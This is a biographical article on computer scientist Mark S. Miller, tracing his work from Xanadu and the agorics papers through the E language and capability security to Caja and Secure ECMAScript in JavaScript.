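# Mark S. Miller: a professional biography, from Xanadu to Agoric and the Foresight Institute

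## Xanadu and the agorics papers, 1976–1994

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who has worked since the 1970s on software that lets parties who do not trust each other cooperate safely. The problem arises when one person's program uses a program somebody else wrote. Each side wants the other's help but does not want to hand over its data or give up control of its machine. Miller has worked on this problem through shared libraries of text, markets inside computers, programming languages and, most recently, contracts written as programs.

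Nearly all of this work builds on objects. An object is a unit of software that keeps its own data and acts only when it receives a message. For example, an object might represent a bank account and hold the number 100. Other objects can send it messages such as "deposit 20" or "report the balance", and the account's own code works out the reply. They can't overwrite the 100 themselves, because no object can read or change another's internal data directly. Programmers call this rule encapsulation, and they adopted it to keep a mistake in one part of a large program from scrambling the data in another. Miller was interested in how the rule works between objects that belong to strangers.

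### From Swarthmore to Memex

Miller's first large project was Xanadu, a system that Ted Nelson had been planning since 1960. It was to be a worldwide library of hypertext, Nelson's word for text with links that a reader can follow. Anyone could publish, quote and comment, and authors would earn a royalty when others read their words. The main published account is *The Curse of Xanadu* (1995), by Gary Wolf, a long and unflattering *Wired* magazine article that draws on interviews with most of the leading participants. Nelson disputes it, and in a 1996 interview that the blog Grand Text Auto (2004) quotes, he called it "libelous" and complained that Wolf had made the team look like blundering hobbyists.

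Miller read Nelson's book *Computer Lib* in 1975. The next year, as a 19-year-old Yale student, he gave a guest talk to Nelson's class at Swarthmore College about his own ideas for a Xanadu-like system. Stuart Greene, one of the students, told him afterwards that the class had been dismayed to find there was another one.

Three years later Nelson gathered his followers in Swarthmore for a summer of coding. Roger Gregory, a programmer and computer repairman from Ann Arbor, rented a house, and Miller came down from Yale. They meant to finish the software, but they spent most of the summer on data structures and wrote some code in August. The hard part was making the software fast, because any passage might link to any other, so every passage had to be quick to retrieve. The machine Gregory bought soon afterwards had only 128 kilobytes of memory.

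The lasting product of this period was tumblers, an addressing scheme that Miller and Gregory devised. A tumbler can identify any stretch of any document, whereas an ordinary file name identifies only a whole file. It encodes the machine, the author, the version and the exact run of bytes, so a reader could link to the second sentence of version 3 of somebody's essay even if the author had never marked that sentence. Miller columns, which display each level of a folder hierarchy in its own column from left to right, also date from Miller's time at Yale.

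Miller graduated in 1980 and went to Datapoint, a San Antonio hardware company that then led the field in computer networking. Greene already worked there, and Nelson joined later. By the mid-1980s Miller had moved to Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed many of the personal computer's basic designs. Gregory kept Xanadu going in his spare time until he met John Walker, the founder of the design-software company Autodesk. In April 1988 Walker announced that Autodesk would buy 80 percent of Xanadu and have it on the market within 18 months.

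Miller came back full time. The reason he gives in *The Open Society and Its Media* (1994), written with Dean Tribble and colleagues, has little to do with publishing. He was afraid of nanotechnology, the prospect of building machines molecule by molecule, and also very excited by it. No individual, he thought, was clever enough to work out how to survive its dangers. The only hope he could see in 1988 was a better medium for a whole society to argue and decide in. (By the time he gave this account he no longer thought it the only one.)

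By then Gregory had put years into a Xanadu server, the central program that stores documents and delivers them to readers. In the first months under Autodesk he sent an early version to outside users, who found it broken. Miller thought repairs would not be enough. The old code handled quotation clumsily, could not keep track of versions, had no security and scaled badly. He and the new manager, Marc Stiegler, threw it out and started again, which meant giving up the 18-month deadline. The new plan was to sketch each part in Smalltalk, a language that suits quick experiments, and then translate the sketch into C++. The design had often changed before the translation began. Michael McClary, one of the translators, once came back to Miller with questions about a lecture on Xanadu's final design and found that the architects had already redesigned everything he meant to ask about.

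Autodesk's share price collapsed in February 1992, and in August the company dropped Xanadu. Jonathan Shapiro, who had joined to write documentation and would later be Miller's thesis adviser, became chief executive and tried to sell the technology to the copy-shop chain Kinko's for tracking royalties. But Nelson held the exclusive right to any royalty-based publishing business, and while he and the programmers fought over control of the company, Kinko's stopped returning calls. A start-up called Memex then licensed the code for insurance records and hired Miller, Tribble and several others, but did not pay all it owed. One November night a group of the programmers, with Miller's approval, carried the computers out of the office. Miller did not regard this as theft, because Memex had never fully paid for the use of the machines. When a lawsuit seemed likely, they returned the computers and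 abandoned the project, and Memex hired Gregory to finish 300,000 lines of code.

### Links, transclusion and detectors

*The Open Society and Its Media* covers only features that were running in the software. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge evolves as people put forward conjectures, the conjectures spread, and criticism weeds out the bad ones. Criticism can do this only if readers can find it. On the Web, a critic can link to the page they are criticizing, but a reader of that page can't get from it to the criticism.

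Readers can follow a Xanadu link in both directions, and an author can attach one to an exact passage without changing the document that contains it. If a writer appeals to the fourth law of thermodynamics, a critic can link a comment to those words saying that there is no fourth law, and everyone who reads the original can see it. Miller and colleagues think that one-way links are actively harmful. A conscientious student in one of two rival schools of thought might follow their own school's criticisms into the other side's literature. The student lands on the passages that their school has refuted most thoroughly, and becomes more certain that the rivals have nothing to offer. With two-way links, the student would also find the rivals' best attacks on their own school. The argument is clever, but Xanadu never had enough readers to test it.

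Transclusion means including a passage in a new document by reference to the shared original. Xanadu kept all content in one pool, and each document was an arrangement of pieces from it. Suppose report Y transcludes a paragraph from an older report X, and a critic reading Y attaches an objection to that paragraph. Because both reports use the same paragraph, the objection also appears in X, even if X's author has never heard of Y. Credit also stays attached to a passage wherever it appears, and Nelson's royalty scheme depended on this.

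A reader can leave a detector on a document and receive notice when somebody edits it or attaches a new link. In Stiegler's demonstration, set at an imaginary widget company, a marketing man links a new requirement to one line of the technical plan and then forgets to telephone the engineer. Her detector alerts her to the link, and she revises the plan. The budget manager, who has a detector on the plan, compares the two versions and corrects the costs.

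In an open system of this kind, worthless comments would bury any famous text. The remedy was to let readers endorse links, so that others could filter by endorsers they trusted. A larger gap, according to the 1994 account, was that the servers were not yet connected to each other. The first product was to serve workgroups inside companies, and the developers planned to join the servers into one library later.

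Miller was unimpressed by the Web, the hypertext system that did spread. "What the Web is doing is easy," he told Wolf, pointing out that it had no transclusion and no way to put links into other people's documents. But he accepted that any better hypertext system would now have to be built on top of it.

### Why Xanadu did not ship

Gregory blamed the rewrite. "I had something that was within six months of shipping," he said, and he compared working through the constant redesign under Miller and Stiegler to repairing a watch on top of a tree house in a gale. Miller answered that the old server could not have rescued Xanadu's reputation even if it had run, that his team had solved the hardest design problems by the end of 1991, and that the money ran out when the new system was close to completion. Asked how close, he also said six months, the figure Nelson recalled hearing whenever he asked.

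Neither estimate is very reliable. Gregory's server had just failed its first outside trial. The experience of Rob Jellinghaus, a young programmer who worked on the system at Memex, casts doubt on Miller's estimate. He found that fetching a single piece of text took some 20 lines of very difficult C++ and was far from fast. Miller and his colleagues themselves reported that the server worked but had performance bugs, and that the front end, the part of the software that a user sees, was preliminary. The features existed, but there was no product that a customer could have used.

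Walker, who had paid for the work, blamed the method. He thought the team should have put a modest product on the market and improved it under competition, instead of trying to design all at once a system for "quadrillions of individuals over billions of years". He called that way of designing software "as bogus as astrology". Walker had promised a product by 1989, which gave him a reason to blame the programmers, but his explanation is probably the best one. The architects gave vague answers when Shapiro asked them to describe a typical customer, and serious work on a front end began only after Autodesk had left. In the passage that Grand Text Auto quotes, Nelson objects to how Wolf portrayed people, especially Gregory, but doesn't dispute this engineering history. Nelson's organisation, Project Xanadu, lists components from the Autodesk-era company as open source.

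### The agorics papers

While still at Xerox PARC, Miller wrote three papers with K. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler had been a frequent guest at Gregory's house. All three papers came out in 1988 in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection that Bernardo Huberman edited. They propose agoric systems, software in which objects buy and sell computing resources and services. The name comes from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace.

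The central paper, *Markets and Computation*, starts from encapsulation and treats it as a form of property. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that the law gives each person a protected sphere in which to plan without interference. Miller and Drexler replace the individual in Hayek's sentence with "object", which produces a fair description of object-oriented programming. They conclude that computer science had reinvented property rights in data. It had not done the same for processor time and memory, which a central program still allocated by fixed rules. They proposed letting objects own and trade those too.

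The case for trade rests on local knowledge. Programmers know what their programs need and how urgently, and no central scheduler can collect all of that knowledge. A price sums up what everyone else would give for the same resource, so an object can use resources sensibly with very little information. Suppose an object has computed a result that costs 4 units to compute again, and other objects request it three times an hour. Keeping the result in memory saves 12 units an hour, so the object should keep it as long as the hourly rent is below 12. If other programs crowd the machine and the rent rises to 15, the object deletes the result, freeing the memory for a better use without any central instruction.

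In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler ask what behaviour such a system would produce. They reran the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who cheat get 1 each, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. Con men, who always cheat, multiply at first by exploiting suckers, who always cooperate. As the suckers disappear, the con men run short of victims, and players who repay each move in kind drive them to extinction. Which strategies last depends on the rules of the game. Nature's rules allow predation, and the survivors have teeth and armour. Human law tries to forbid theft but mostly punishes it afterwards. Inside a computer, encapsulation can make the theft of data or money impossible, so objects have to earn their income by being useful to others. Objects can still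 lie to each other, so Miller and Drexler expect the successful ones to be wary as well as productive. They present these ideas as hypotheses to test.

*Incentive Engineering* describes a market for computer memory. Landlords charge objects rent for the space they occupy, at a rate set by auction. An object pays from the fees it earns, and one that is seldom used but might be needed can charge its clients a retainer. An object that cannot pay loses its space. Rent replaces garbage collection, the routine by which a system frees memory that no program needs any more, and it handles a case that ordinary collectors cannot. When three companies each hold an object, and the objects refer to one another in a ring that nobody uses, each company sees a reference from outside and keeps its object forever. Under rent, no money enters the ring, so all three objects are soon evicted.

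Retainers create a free-rider problem, since each client would rather let the others pay. Miller and Drexler propose treating a retainer as an investment, which the object repays by adding a surcharge to every later use and giving the money to the clients who kept it alive. This requires clients to forecast their use honestly, and much of the paper is spent trying to make honest forecasts profitable. Miller and Drexler concede that a full analysis would be complex.

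### The escalator auction

Processor time is harder to sell than memory. A processor runs tasks in short slices, and a task waiting for a slice is not running, so it cannot bid. Suppose each slice goes to the highest posted bid, and task A has posted a bid of 0 while task B posts 10 for each slice. B wins every slice, so A never runs and cannot detect that its bid is too low or raise it. The paper compares the situation to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

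The way out is to have bids rise by themselves. A task places its bid on one of several escalators, each of which lifts the bids on it at a fixed rate, while one stationary escalator holds bids that do not move. At the start of each slice the auction house runs the task with the highest bid and charges it the amount of the second-highest. Put A's bid of 0 on an escalator that rises 2 units a second, and let B renew a fixed bid of 10 for every slice:

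| Time | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Price paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 1 s | 2 | 10 | B | 2 |
| 4 s | 8 | 10 | B | 8 |
| just after 5 s | just over 10 | 10 | A | 10 |

After its slice, A goes back to 0 and starts to climb again. If a slice lasts a tenth of a second, A gets roughly one slice in fifty. It would get about one in ten if the escalator rose 10 units a second. B pays more the longer A has been waiting.

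B could try to shut A out by posting bids of 20, then 40, then 80, so a house rule caps opening bids. With a cap of 50, after 25 seconds A's bid is higher than any new bid B can post. A task on the fastest escalator will therefore eventually run if it can pay.

When the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders gain nothing by guessing what others will offer. If a slice is worth 12 to a task, the task should bid 12. If it bids 9, it might lose a slice it could have had for 10, and if it bids 15, it might end up paying 14. When winners pay their own bids, each bidder does better by guessing the other bids and going slightly above them, which gives the system no information about what the slice is worth.

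If every task bids 0 on the fastest escalator, the auction reduces to ordinary turn-taking, except that a program that splits itself into ten tasks has to pay for each of its ten turns. Ordinary turn-taking would give it those turns for free.

### Why nobody had built one

Miller and Drexler ask why software markets did not already exist if they were such a good and fairly obvious idea. They answer that better programming tools had so far let small, trusting teams manage ever larger programs, so nobody urgently needed cooperation between strangers. They add that in small systems the overhead of accounting and haggling exceeds the gain, and that the big research networks served academics, who already rewarded useful software with reputation. These explanations are plausible, but they would also be true if agoric systems were never going to be worth the overhead. Miller and Drexler bet that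 markets would become worthwhile as systems grew, and Miller kept to that bet through two later companies, Agorics Inc. and Agoric.

Other researchers took up the idea. Wellman, in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), cites *Markets and Computation* and uses prices in an artificial economy to decide how several kinds of goods should move through a shared network. *MarketBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents as market participants, cites Wellman and points out that such mechanisms depend on agents being able to estimate their own costs accurately. The escalator auction has a similar requirement. Its second-price rule gives a task an incentive to bid what a slice is worth to it, but the task can do so only if it can estimate that value.

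## The E language and the doctoral thesis, 1994–2007

In 1994 Miller co-founded Agorics Inc., which gave him a chance to try out the computing markets that he and Drexler had proposed. He was technical lead on WebMart, a framework for electronic commerce at Sun Microsystems' research laboratory. According to the vita in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), he demonstrated an auction of network bandwidth at the Interop trade show six months after the work for Sun began. From 1994 to 2001 he also co-directed a project at George Mason University on what economists could learn from software engineers.

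At Agorics, Miller also contributed to Joule, Dean Tribble's language for programs whose parts run at the same time on many machines. Joule was one of the main ancestors of E, the language Miller worked on for the next decade.

### Electric Communities

Chip Morningstar, Randy Farmer and Douglas Crockford founded Electric Communities in 1993 as a three-person consultancy. They wanted to go beyond Habitat, an early graphical online world that ran on one central server and that users could not extend. Morningstar recalls in *The Vision* (2004), on the Habitat Chronicles blog, that long discussions with Tribble and Miller shaped their plans. Morningstar and Farmer had worked at a company that shared offices with Xanadu. Joule was the founders' first choice of language for the new system.

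In the end the company added Joule's ideas to a restricted form of Java. People now call the result Original-E, to distinguish it from its successor. Miller joined in 1996 as chief architect and led the work on both languages. The Reno Project's *EC Habitats* timeline dates E's release to March 1996, and a company job advertisement from that April, in the project's *EC Habitats Job Listings*, lists E as a keyword. Both probably refer to Original-E, since the redesigned language dates from 1997. Agoric, where Miller is now chief scientist, describes him as E's main designer in its short biography *Mark S. Miller*. Dan Bornstein, Crockford, Morningstar and others created E with him.

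The company used Original-E to build EC Habitats, also known as Microcosm, a 3D world where people could meet, talk and exchange objects. It had no central server. Each user's computer managed that user's objects, so programs belonging to strangers had to interact directly. Crockford's *Communities.com Intellectual Property* (2001) says that the system ran well in its first trial, but only on very expensive machines, and that the company mothballed it in May 1998. Users never got to add behaviour of their own. Miller says the company held that feature back until it could make it secure, and failed before doing so. EC Habitats is now open source, and the Reno Project's *EC Habitats Hack Day* announced an event in January 2024 to get it running again.

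Electric Communities also released an open-source language, which Crockford calls EZ and describes as much lighter than E, with the same security properties. He adds that the ERights organisation had taken over its development, so EZ is probably the language that Miller calls E. Miller coordinated the open-source project from 1998, and in 2000 he founded a company, Combex, to find commercial uses for it. In 2003 he became a visiting scientist at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories. The project's news page, ERights, reported that he changed jobs "in order to keep working on the same thing". He was also working on his doctorate at Johns Hopkins University.

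### References as permissions

In an example from Miller's thesis, a user named Barb opens a spreadsheet, calc.xls, that contains code exploiting a bug in Excel. The attacker can then delete Barb's files and mail the spreadsheet to her friends, although Barb made no mistake and her operating system worked correctly. The operating system keeps a list for each file of who may do what with it. When Excel tries to delete a file, the system checks only whether Barb has permission to delete it. She does, so the system allows the deletion, even though she only wanted to edit a budget.

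The principle of least authority is to give each program only the power that its task needs. Excel needs to edit one file, but nobody knows in advance which file that will be. Miller's solution is to hand over the power together with the request. He illustrates it with two Unix commands that both copy foo.txt into bar.txt:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. To open whatever files the user might name, the program needs access to all of them.
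- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, open the two files and pass them on. The copying program needs access to nothing else.

Unix in fact runs both programs with all of the user's power, but only the first one needs it.

In E, every reference to an object works like the open files in the second command. It is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives the right to use it. An object can affect only what it holds references to. Some references exist when the system starts, and after that an object can get others in three ways.

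A desktop program, for example, might start out with references to all of Barb's files. It creates a spreadsheet program and, for a moment, holds the only reference to it (creation). It can also give the new program references, such as one to a window on the screen (endowment). When Barb double-clicks calc.xls, the desktop sends the spreadsheet program a message with a reference to that file, which Miller calls introduction. Only an object that already has references to both parties can introduce them, and it has to choose to.

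If an attacker now takes over the spreadsheet program, calc.xls is lost. But the program can't delete Barb's other files or send mail, because it has no references to them and can't turn a file name into one. Following the references outward from the spreadsheet program shows the worst case. This argument fails if objects have any other way to affect each other, as they do in ordinary Java, where two objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other.

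### Alice pays Bob

Miller, Morningstar and Bill Frantz applied the model to money in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that enforces its own terms. Each new kind seemed to require a new cryptographic protocol, and such protocols are difficult and expensive to design. The three proposed building contracts out of capabilities instead. Their simplest example is a currency written in about two dozen lines of E.

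A mint is an object that creates purses with any starting balance. A purse can report its balance, produce a new empty purse of the same currency and accept a deposit from another purse. Suppose Alice has 100 units and wants to pay Bob 10. She uses her purse to create an empty one, deposits 10 units into it and sends Bob a reference to it. Bob then deposits those 10 units into his own purse.

| | Alice's purse | Payment purse | Bob's purse |
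| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | none | 0 |
| Alice fills the payment purse | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Bob deposits the payment | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Each purse has a private routine that subtracts an amount from its balance and rejects negative amounts or amounts above the balance. The purse provides this routine only inside a sealed box, which only the same mint's code can open. To accept the deposit, Bob's purse gets the box from the payment purse, opens it, runs the routine to subtract 10, and then adds 10 to its own balance. If any step fails, the addition doesn't happen.

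Alice could write an object that looks like a purse and reports a balance of a million, but she couldn't pay Bob with it. She can't make a box with the mint's seal, so Bob's purse couldn't open whatever she supplied. Bob can't take more than 10, because he has no reference to Alice's main purse and the payment purse contains only 10. He can ask the payment purse for its sealed box, but he can't open it himself.

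Bob has to make the deposit before he hands over any goods, because until then Alice still has a reference to the payment purse and could take the money back. Both also have to trust whoever holds the mint, since that person can create as much of the currency as they like. Miller and his co-authors weren't suggesting that anyone run a real currency this way.

### Event loops and promises

The purse code is safe only if nothing else happens between checking the balance and subtracting from it. If two deposits drew on the same purse at the same moment, both might find 10 units there before either removed them. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make one activity wait until another has finished. But locks can cause deadlock, in which two activities wait for each other forever.

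E groups objects into vats. Each vat runs what programmers call an event loop: it keeps a queue of messages and finishes each one before starting the next. Objects in the same vat can call each other and get an immediate answer, so the mint and its purses belong in one vat. An object in another vat, perhaps on another continent, can only add a message to the queue, and it then carries on with its own work. Deadlock can't occur because no vat waits for another.

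Queues also help inside a single vat. Suppose an account sends each new balance to a finance program and then to a spreadsheet. The balance drops to 50. If the account calls the finance program directly, that program might respond by depositing 200, and the account would then send 250 to both programs before it had sent 50 to the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would receive 250 first and 50 second, and go on displaying the wrong balance. In E, the account can queue both notices of 50 before either program reacts, so the spreadsheet receives the balances in the right order.

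In E, a sender that doesn't wait for an answer gets a promise, which is a placeholder for the result. The sender can send messages to the promise before the result arrives.

Suppose a program in New York needs a warehouse computer in Tokyo to ship a product to a customer, and a round trip takes 0.2 seconds. The program has to look up the product, look up the customer, and then send the product's record a message to arrange delivery to that customer. If it waits for each answer, it needs three round trips, or 0.6 seconds. Sending the two lookups together reduces this to two trips. In E, the program sends the third message along with the lookups, addressing it to the promise for the product and enclosing the promise for the customer. The Tokyo machine fills in the results as it finds them, so the whole job takes one round trip, or 0.2 seconds. A chain of ten such requests would also take one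 trip instead of ten, as long as all the objects were in Tokyo. If a lookup fails, its promise breaks, and so does every promise that depends on it, so the error still reaches the program in New York.

Miller expected this saving to matter more as computers got faster, because "New York is not getting any closer to Tokyo". He credits the technique, promise pipelining, to Barbara Liskov and Liuba Shrira. The Xanadu team independently reinvented it around 1989 for a client-server system, and E extended it to peer-to-peer systems.

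Promises can also get stuck when computing a result requires the result itself. Miller knew of only two such bugs in the experience of perhaps 60 programmers and two large systems. He admitted that others may have gone unnoticed.

### Three myths

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1965, long before E, but later researchers argued that capability systems could not enforce some basic security policies. Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro replied in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), which disputes three beliefs about capabilities.

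The equivalence myth is the mistaken belief that capabilities and access lists are two ways of writing down the same information. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row. But the table shows only who has access at one moment. It leaves out how access can spread and whether a program receives its power along with each request.

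Capability systems can stop a program from passing its access on to others, contrary to the confinement myth. The myth would be true if a program could give a reference to any recipient it chose, but under the rules of introduction it must also hold a reference to the recipient. A program that starts with no references to the outside therefore can't leak its access.

A capability can be taken back after it has been given away, contrary to the irrevocability myth. Redell's caretaker, a pattern from 1974, shows how. If Alice wants to lend Bob the use of an object, Carol, she creates a caretaker that forwards messages to Carol while a switch is on. She gives Bob a reference to the caretaker and keeps the switch. When she turns it off, Bob's messages stop reaching Carol. The weakness of this simple version is that Carol might reply to Bob with a reference to herself. A more elaborate version,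 the membrane, puts a caretaker around every reference that passes in either direction.

The Usenix conference rejected the paper, and ERights published the rejection. The replies are convincing for a single machine. Between machines whose owners don't trust each other, a reference has to be sent as a secret number, which a dishonest machine can copy and pass along through any channel. Miller accepts in the thesis that some of the model's guarantees can't hold between such machines.

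### The thesis

Miller received his doctorate from Johns Hopkins in 2006, 26 years after leaving Yale, with Shapiro as his adviser. In his thesis, he explains why researchers kept believing that revocation was impossible. They had studied permission, the right to use an object directly. Miller thinks security depends on authority, which covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs. If Alice may write to the password file and writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file but not the permission. Similarly, with the caretaker, Bob never had permission to use Carol, so an auditor who looks only at permissions will find that Alice had nothing to revoke.

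Nobody can calculate authority exactly, because that would mean predicting what every program will do. Assuming that every object does the worst its references allow gives an upper limit. But under this assumption the caretaker would give away its reference to Carol, so many safe arrangements are ruled out. Miller compromises by taking account of how a few trusted objects, such as the caretaker, behave and assuming the worst of the rest.

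He also argues that access control and concurrency control are one problem. Access control determines which effects an object can cause, and concurrency control determines when it can cause them. Both must allow the effects that cooperation needs and prevent harmful ones, and in E, objects cause all of these effects through references.

His best evidence is a case where neither kind of control is enough alone. Suppose Alice tells a document on a distant machine to delete its salary figures, then sends Bob a reference to the document. Bob is allowed to read it, but if his request arrives before Alice's, he sees the salaries. Requiring each sender's own messages to arrive in order doesn't prevent this. The next stricter rule in common use would, but cryptography can't enforce it between machines that distrust each other. E uses a rule of intermediate strength. Messages Bob sends through his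 reference are delivered only after those Alice had sent through hers before she passed it on, so in giving him access she also limits when his messages can arrive.

The thesis defines authority informally, which is a real gap given how much depends on the term. Miller writes that causation is "surprisingly tricky to reason about". If a caretaker forwards only messages that contain a secret number, whether Bob has authority over Carol depends on whether he could learn or guess the number. The designers of Joe-E, a secure subset of Java, avoided this difficulty by assuming that anyone might already know anything, but this left them unable to reason about secrets at all.

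Fred Spiessens, Peter Van Roy and Yves Jaradin did much of the early formal work. Their tool, SCOLL, takes a description of what each object might do and calculates a limit on the authority that can result. Later research includes *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World*, which Miller wrote with Sophia Drossopoulou, James Noble and Toby Murray.

### How far E was used

The most ambitious programs in E were CapDesk, a desktop that Marc Stiegler built on the principle of Barb's double-click, and a companion web browser. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a security review by David Wagner and Tribble, who found many vulnerabilities but called E's architecture "a promising direction in computer security research". Tribble had been writing papers with Miller since at least 1986, so the review was only partly independent.

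At Hewlett-Packard, Miller contributed to the Virus-Safe Computing Initiative, whose Polaris system brought some of the same protection to Windows XP. Polaris ran Excel in a separate user account that started with almost no power and gained access to a file when the user opened it. If Barb had used Polaris, the malicious spreadsheet could have damaged little besides itself. Polaris required no changes to Excel or Windows, which made it much easier to adopt than a new language. But it couldn't restrict parts of Excel separately, so each part still had access to everything the others did.

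E was never widely used. Miller describes CapDesk and its browser as proofs of concept and concedes that Erlang, a similarly designed language that Ericsson used in its telephone switches, had demonstrated its reliability far more than E had. E's ideas spread further. Twisted, a networking library for Python, adopted E's event loops and promises, and more than 50 applications reportedly used Twisted by 2006. Spritely Goblins, a more recent system for distributed programming, includes a version of the mint based on the 2000 paper. In *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment*, Jessica Tallon presents an alternative that works without immediate calls between objects. Programmers had generally thought such calls were necessary to keep a mint like this simple.

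## JavaScript security at Google and the founding of Agoric, since 2007

Programmers had to learn a new language to get the benefits of E, and few did. JavaScript was already in every web browser and had much the same problem Miller had designed E to solve. He joined Google as a research scientist around 2007 and spent about ten years there, working on ways to run strangers' JavaScript safely.

A web page can load scripts from several servers, such as a map from one company and an advertisement from another. The browser runs them all in one environment, where each script can read what the user types, alter the page and replace functions that the others rely on. Much of the online advertising business depended on this arrangement. By 2007, advertising brokers were distributing malicious ads without knowing it.

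A site owner could put an outside script in an iframe, a separate page nested inside the main one, but then the script and the page could hardly interact. Or the owner could remove all scripts from outside material, as webmail services did with incoming messages. A script left in a message could have deleted the user's whole inbox as soon as the user opened the message. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *Caja*, complained that such filters "disinfect the patient but leave a corpse".

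### Caja

Caja, which is Spanish for "box", let a site include outside scripts while limiting what they could do. Ihab Awad, one of its developers, recalls in *Google Caja* that he had heard Miller and two colleagues from Hewlett-Packard present their work on capabilities, which solved a problem he was having with shared objects. When Miller came to Google, he says, the two of them joined Mike Samuel, who already had a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. Ben Laurie led the project in its early days, according to the blog posts in *Tag Archives*, and Jasvir Nagra led it later. Miller designed the JavaScript part.

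The team had noticed that a large part of JavaScript already followed the object-capability rules. Caja's translator rejected scripts that used the most dangerous features outside that part. It rewrote the scripts it accepted, adding checks wherever it couldn't tell in advance what they would do. For example, if a script changed a property of an object but worked out the property's name only while running, the translator replaced that instruction with a call to a routine that checked the name first.

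A rewritten script also had no access to the real page. When it used a global variable, it got whatever the host page had supplied under that name. Miller and his co-authors compared this to how an operating system gives each program its own view of memory. If the host supplied an object that could draw in one rectangle of the page, an advertisement could fill that rectangle but had no reference to the password box next to it.

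MySpace and Yahoo both deployed early versions of Caja in 2008. Willison (2008), in *30th October 2008*, reported that Yahoo's new application platform relied on it, and was surprised to learn that it was ready for production. Google used Caja in Apps Script to confine user-written scripts. Awad's team also showed how it could put live programs inside the shared documents of Google Wave, a collaboration service. Google cancelled Wave two days after the demonstration.

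Caja had critics from the start. In *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, West (2008) objected that a form protected by Caja was useless to anyone who had turned JavaScript off. He preferred ADsafe, a system by Douglas Crockford, Miller's former colleague at Electric Communities. ADsafe checked that a script followed strict rules and then ran it unchanged. West thought this would be as safe as Caja, and more elegant, provided the rules were solid.

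Google archived Caja on January 31, 2021, citing known vulnerabilities and a lack of the maintenance needed to keep up with web security research. It pointed users to Closure, another of its toolkits. By then Miller had spent more than a decade trying to get the protections into JavaScript itself.

### Changing the standard

TC39 is the Ecma International committee that sets the JavaScript standard. Miller and Crockford both worked on the standard's fifth edition, published in December 2009, while building their rival systems. The committee couldn't break existing web pages, so it could close only the security holes that ordinary code didn't depend on.

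Before the fifth edition, any script with a reference to an object could usually replace the object's methods. The new edition added `Object.freeze`, which prevents anyone from adding, changing or removing an object's properties. Awad calls this a direct result of Miller's advocacy, but Crockford had pressed for it too.

Miller also influenced the settings that control each property. Neil Mix, a contributor to the committee's mailing list, suggested names such as "writable". Miller then proposed naming every setting for what it allows and leaving a new property's settings off until the programmer switches them on. These defaults are good security practice, but they made the new `Object.create` feature awkward to use. It can define all of an object's properties in one step, but programmers who want ordinary behaviour have to switch on three settings for each property, and few use it this way.

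The committee jointly developed strict mode, a more restrictive version of JavaScript that programmers can opt into and that closes several leaks. In older JavaScript, a function that simply returned the value of `this` would return the global object when called in the ordinary way, giving access to the entire page. In strict mode it returns `undefined`. *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), by Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, describes another leak. A trusted function might receive a secret and then call an untrusted function to check whether it had the secret too. In many browsers, the untrusted function could read the secret by looking up what its caller had received, which strict mode forbids.

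The committee added weak maps and proxies in the 2015 edition. Miller had proposed weak maps, and he designed proxies with Tom Van Cutsem, a computer scientist in Brussels. A weak map is a table whose keys are objects. A mint can use a private weak map instead of the sealed boxes in the E version. The map holds each purse's subtraction routine and has no entry for a counterfeit purse. A proxy is an object that can stand in for any other and intercept everything programs do to it, so programmers can use proxies to build caretakers and membranes.

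Promises entered the standard in the same edition, and more people share the credit for them. Miller had proposed adding E's promises and a way to send messages to them. According to Agoric's *Team*, Kris Kowal's library Q introduced JavaScript programmers to promises. The 2015 edition left out the operator Miller wanted for sending messages to distant objects, so programmers still needed a library to get the time savings that E offered between New York and Tokyo.

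In *Securing EcmaScript 5*, Miller called the third edition of EcmaScript one of the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and the fifth edition one of the easiest. For the third edition, Caja had needed a complex translator on a server, and its checks slowed scripts down. For the fifth, he said, a download of about three kilobytes was enough, and scripts ran at full speed.

### SES and the counter

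Crockford had also proposed Secure ECMAScript (SES), a separate secure dialect that wouldn't have to run old code. A working group met four times in 2008 and 2009, but TC39 gave up on standardising a second language. The Caja team instead built SES as a restricted form of ordinary JavaScript. Miller is one of the champions who present TC39's *Draft Proposal for SES (Secure EcmaScript)* to the committee and argue for it.

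SES first freezes the built-in objects that all scripts share. All arrays get their methods from one common object, so a script that replaced the sorting method there would change how every other script sorted its arrays. SES then runs each piece of code in a compartment with its own global variables. A compartment contains the basic language and whatever its creator adds, but no web page or network connection by default. Code that mentions `window`, the browser's name for the page, therefore produces an error unless the creator has added something by that name.

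Miller has used the same example since the 2008 Caja specification, including in his 2011 slides, *Secure Distributed Programming On EcmaScript 5 HTML5 Platforms*. In TC39's version, Alice runs a program that accepts plug-ins from Bill and Joan, neither of whom she trusts. Her program has a counter with one function that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1. She puts the adding function in Bill's compartment and the subtracting function in Joan's, and names both `change`.

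| What happens | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Alice creates the counter | 0 |
| Bill's plug-in calls `change()` | 1 |
| Bill's plug-in calls `change()` again | 2 |
| Joan's plug-in calls `change()` | 1 |
| Bill's plug-in looks for a way to subtract and finds none | 1 |

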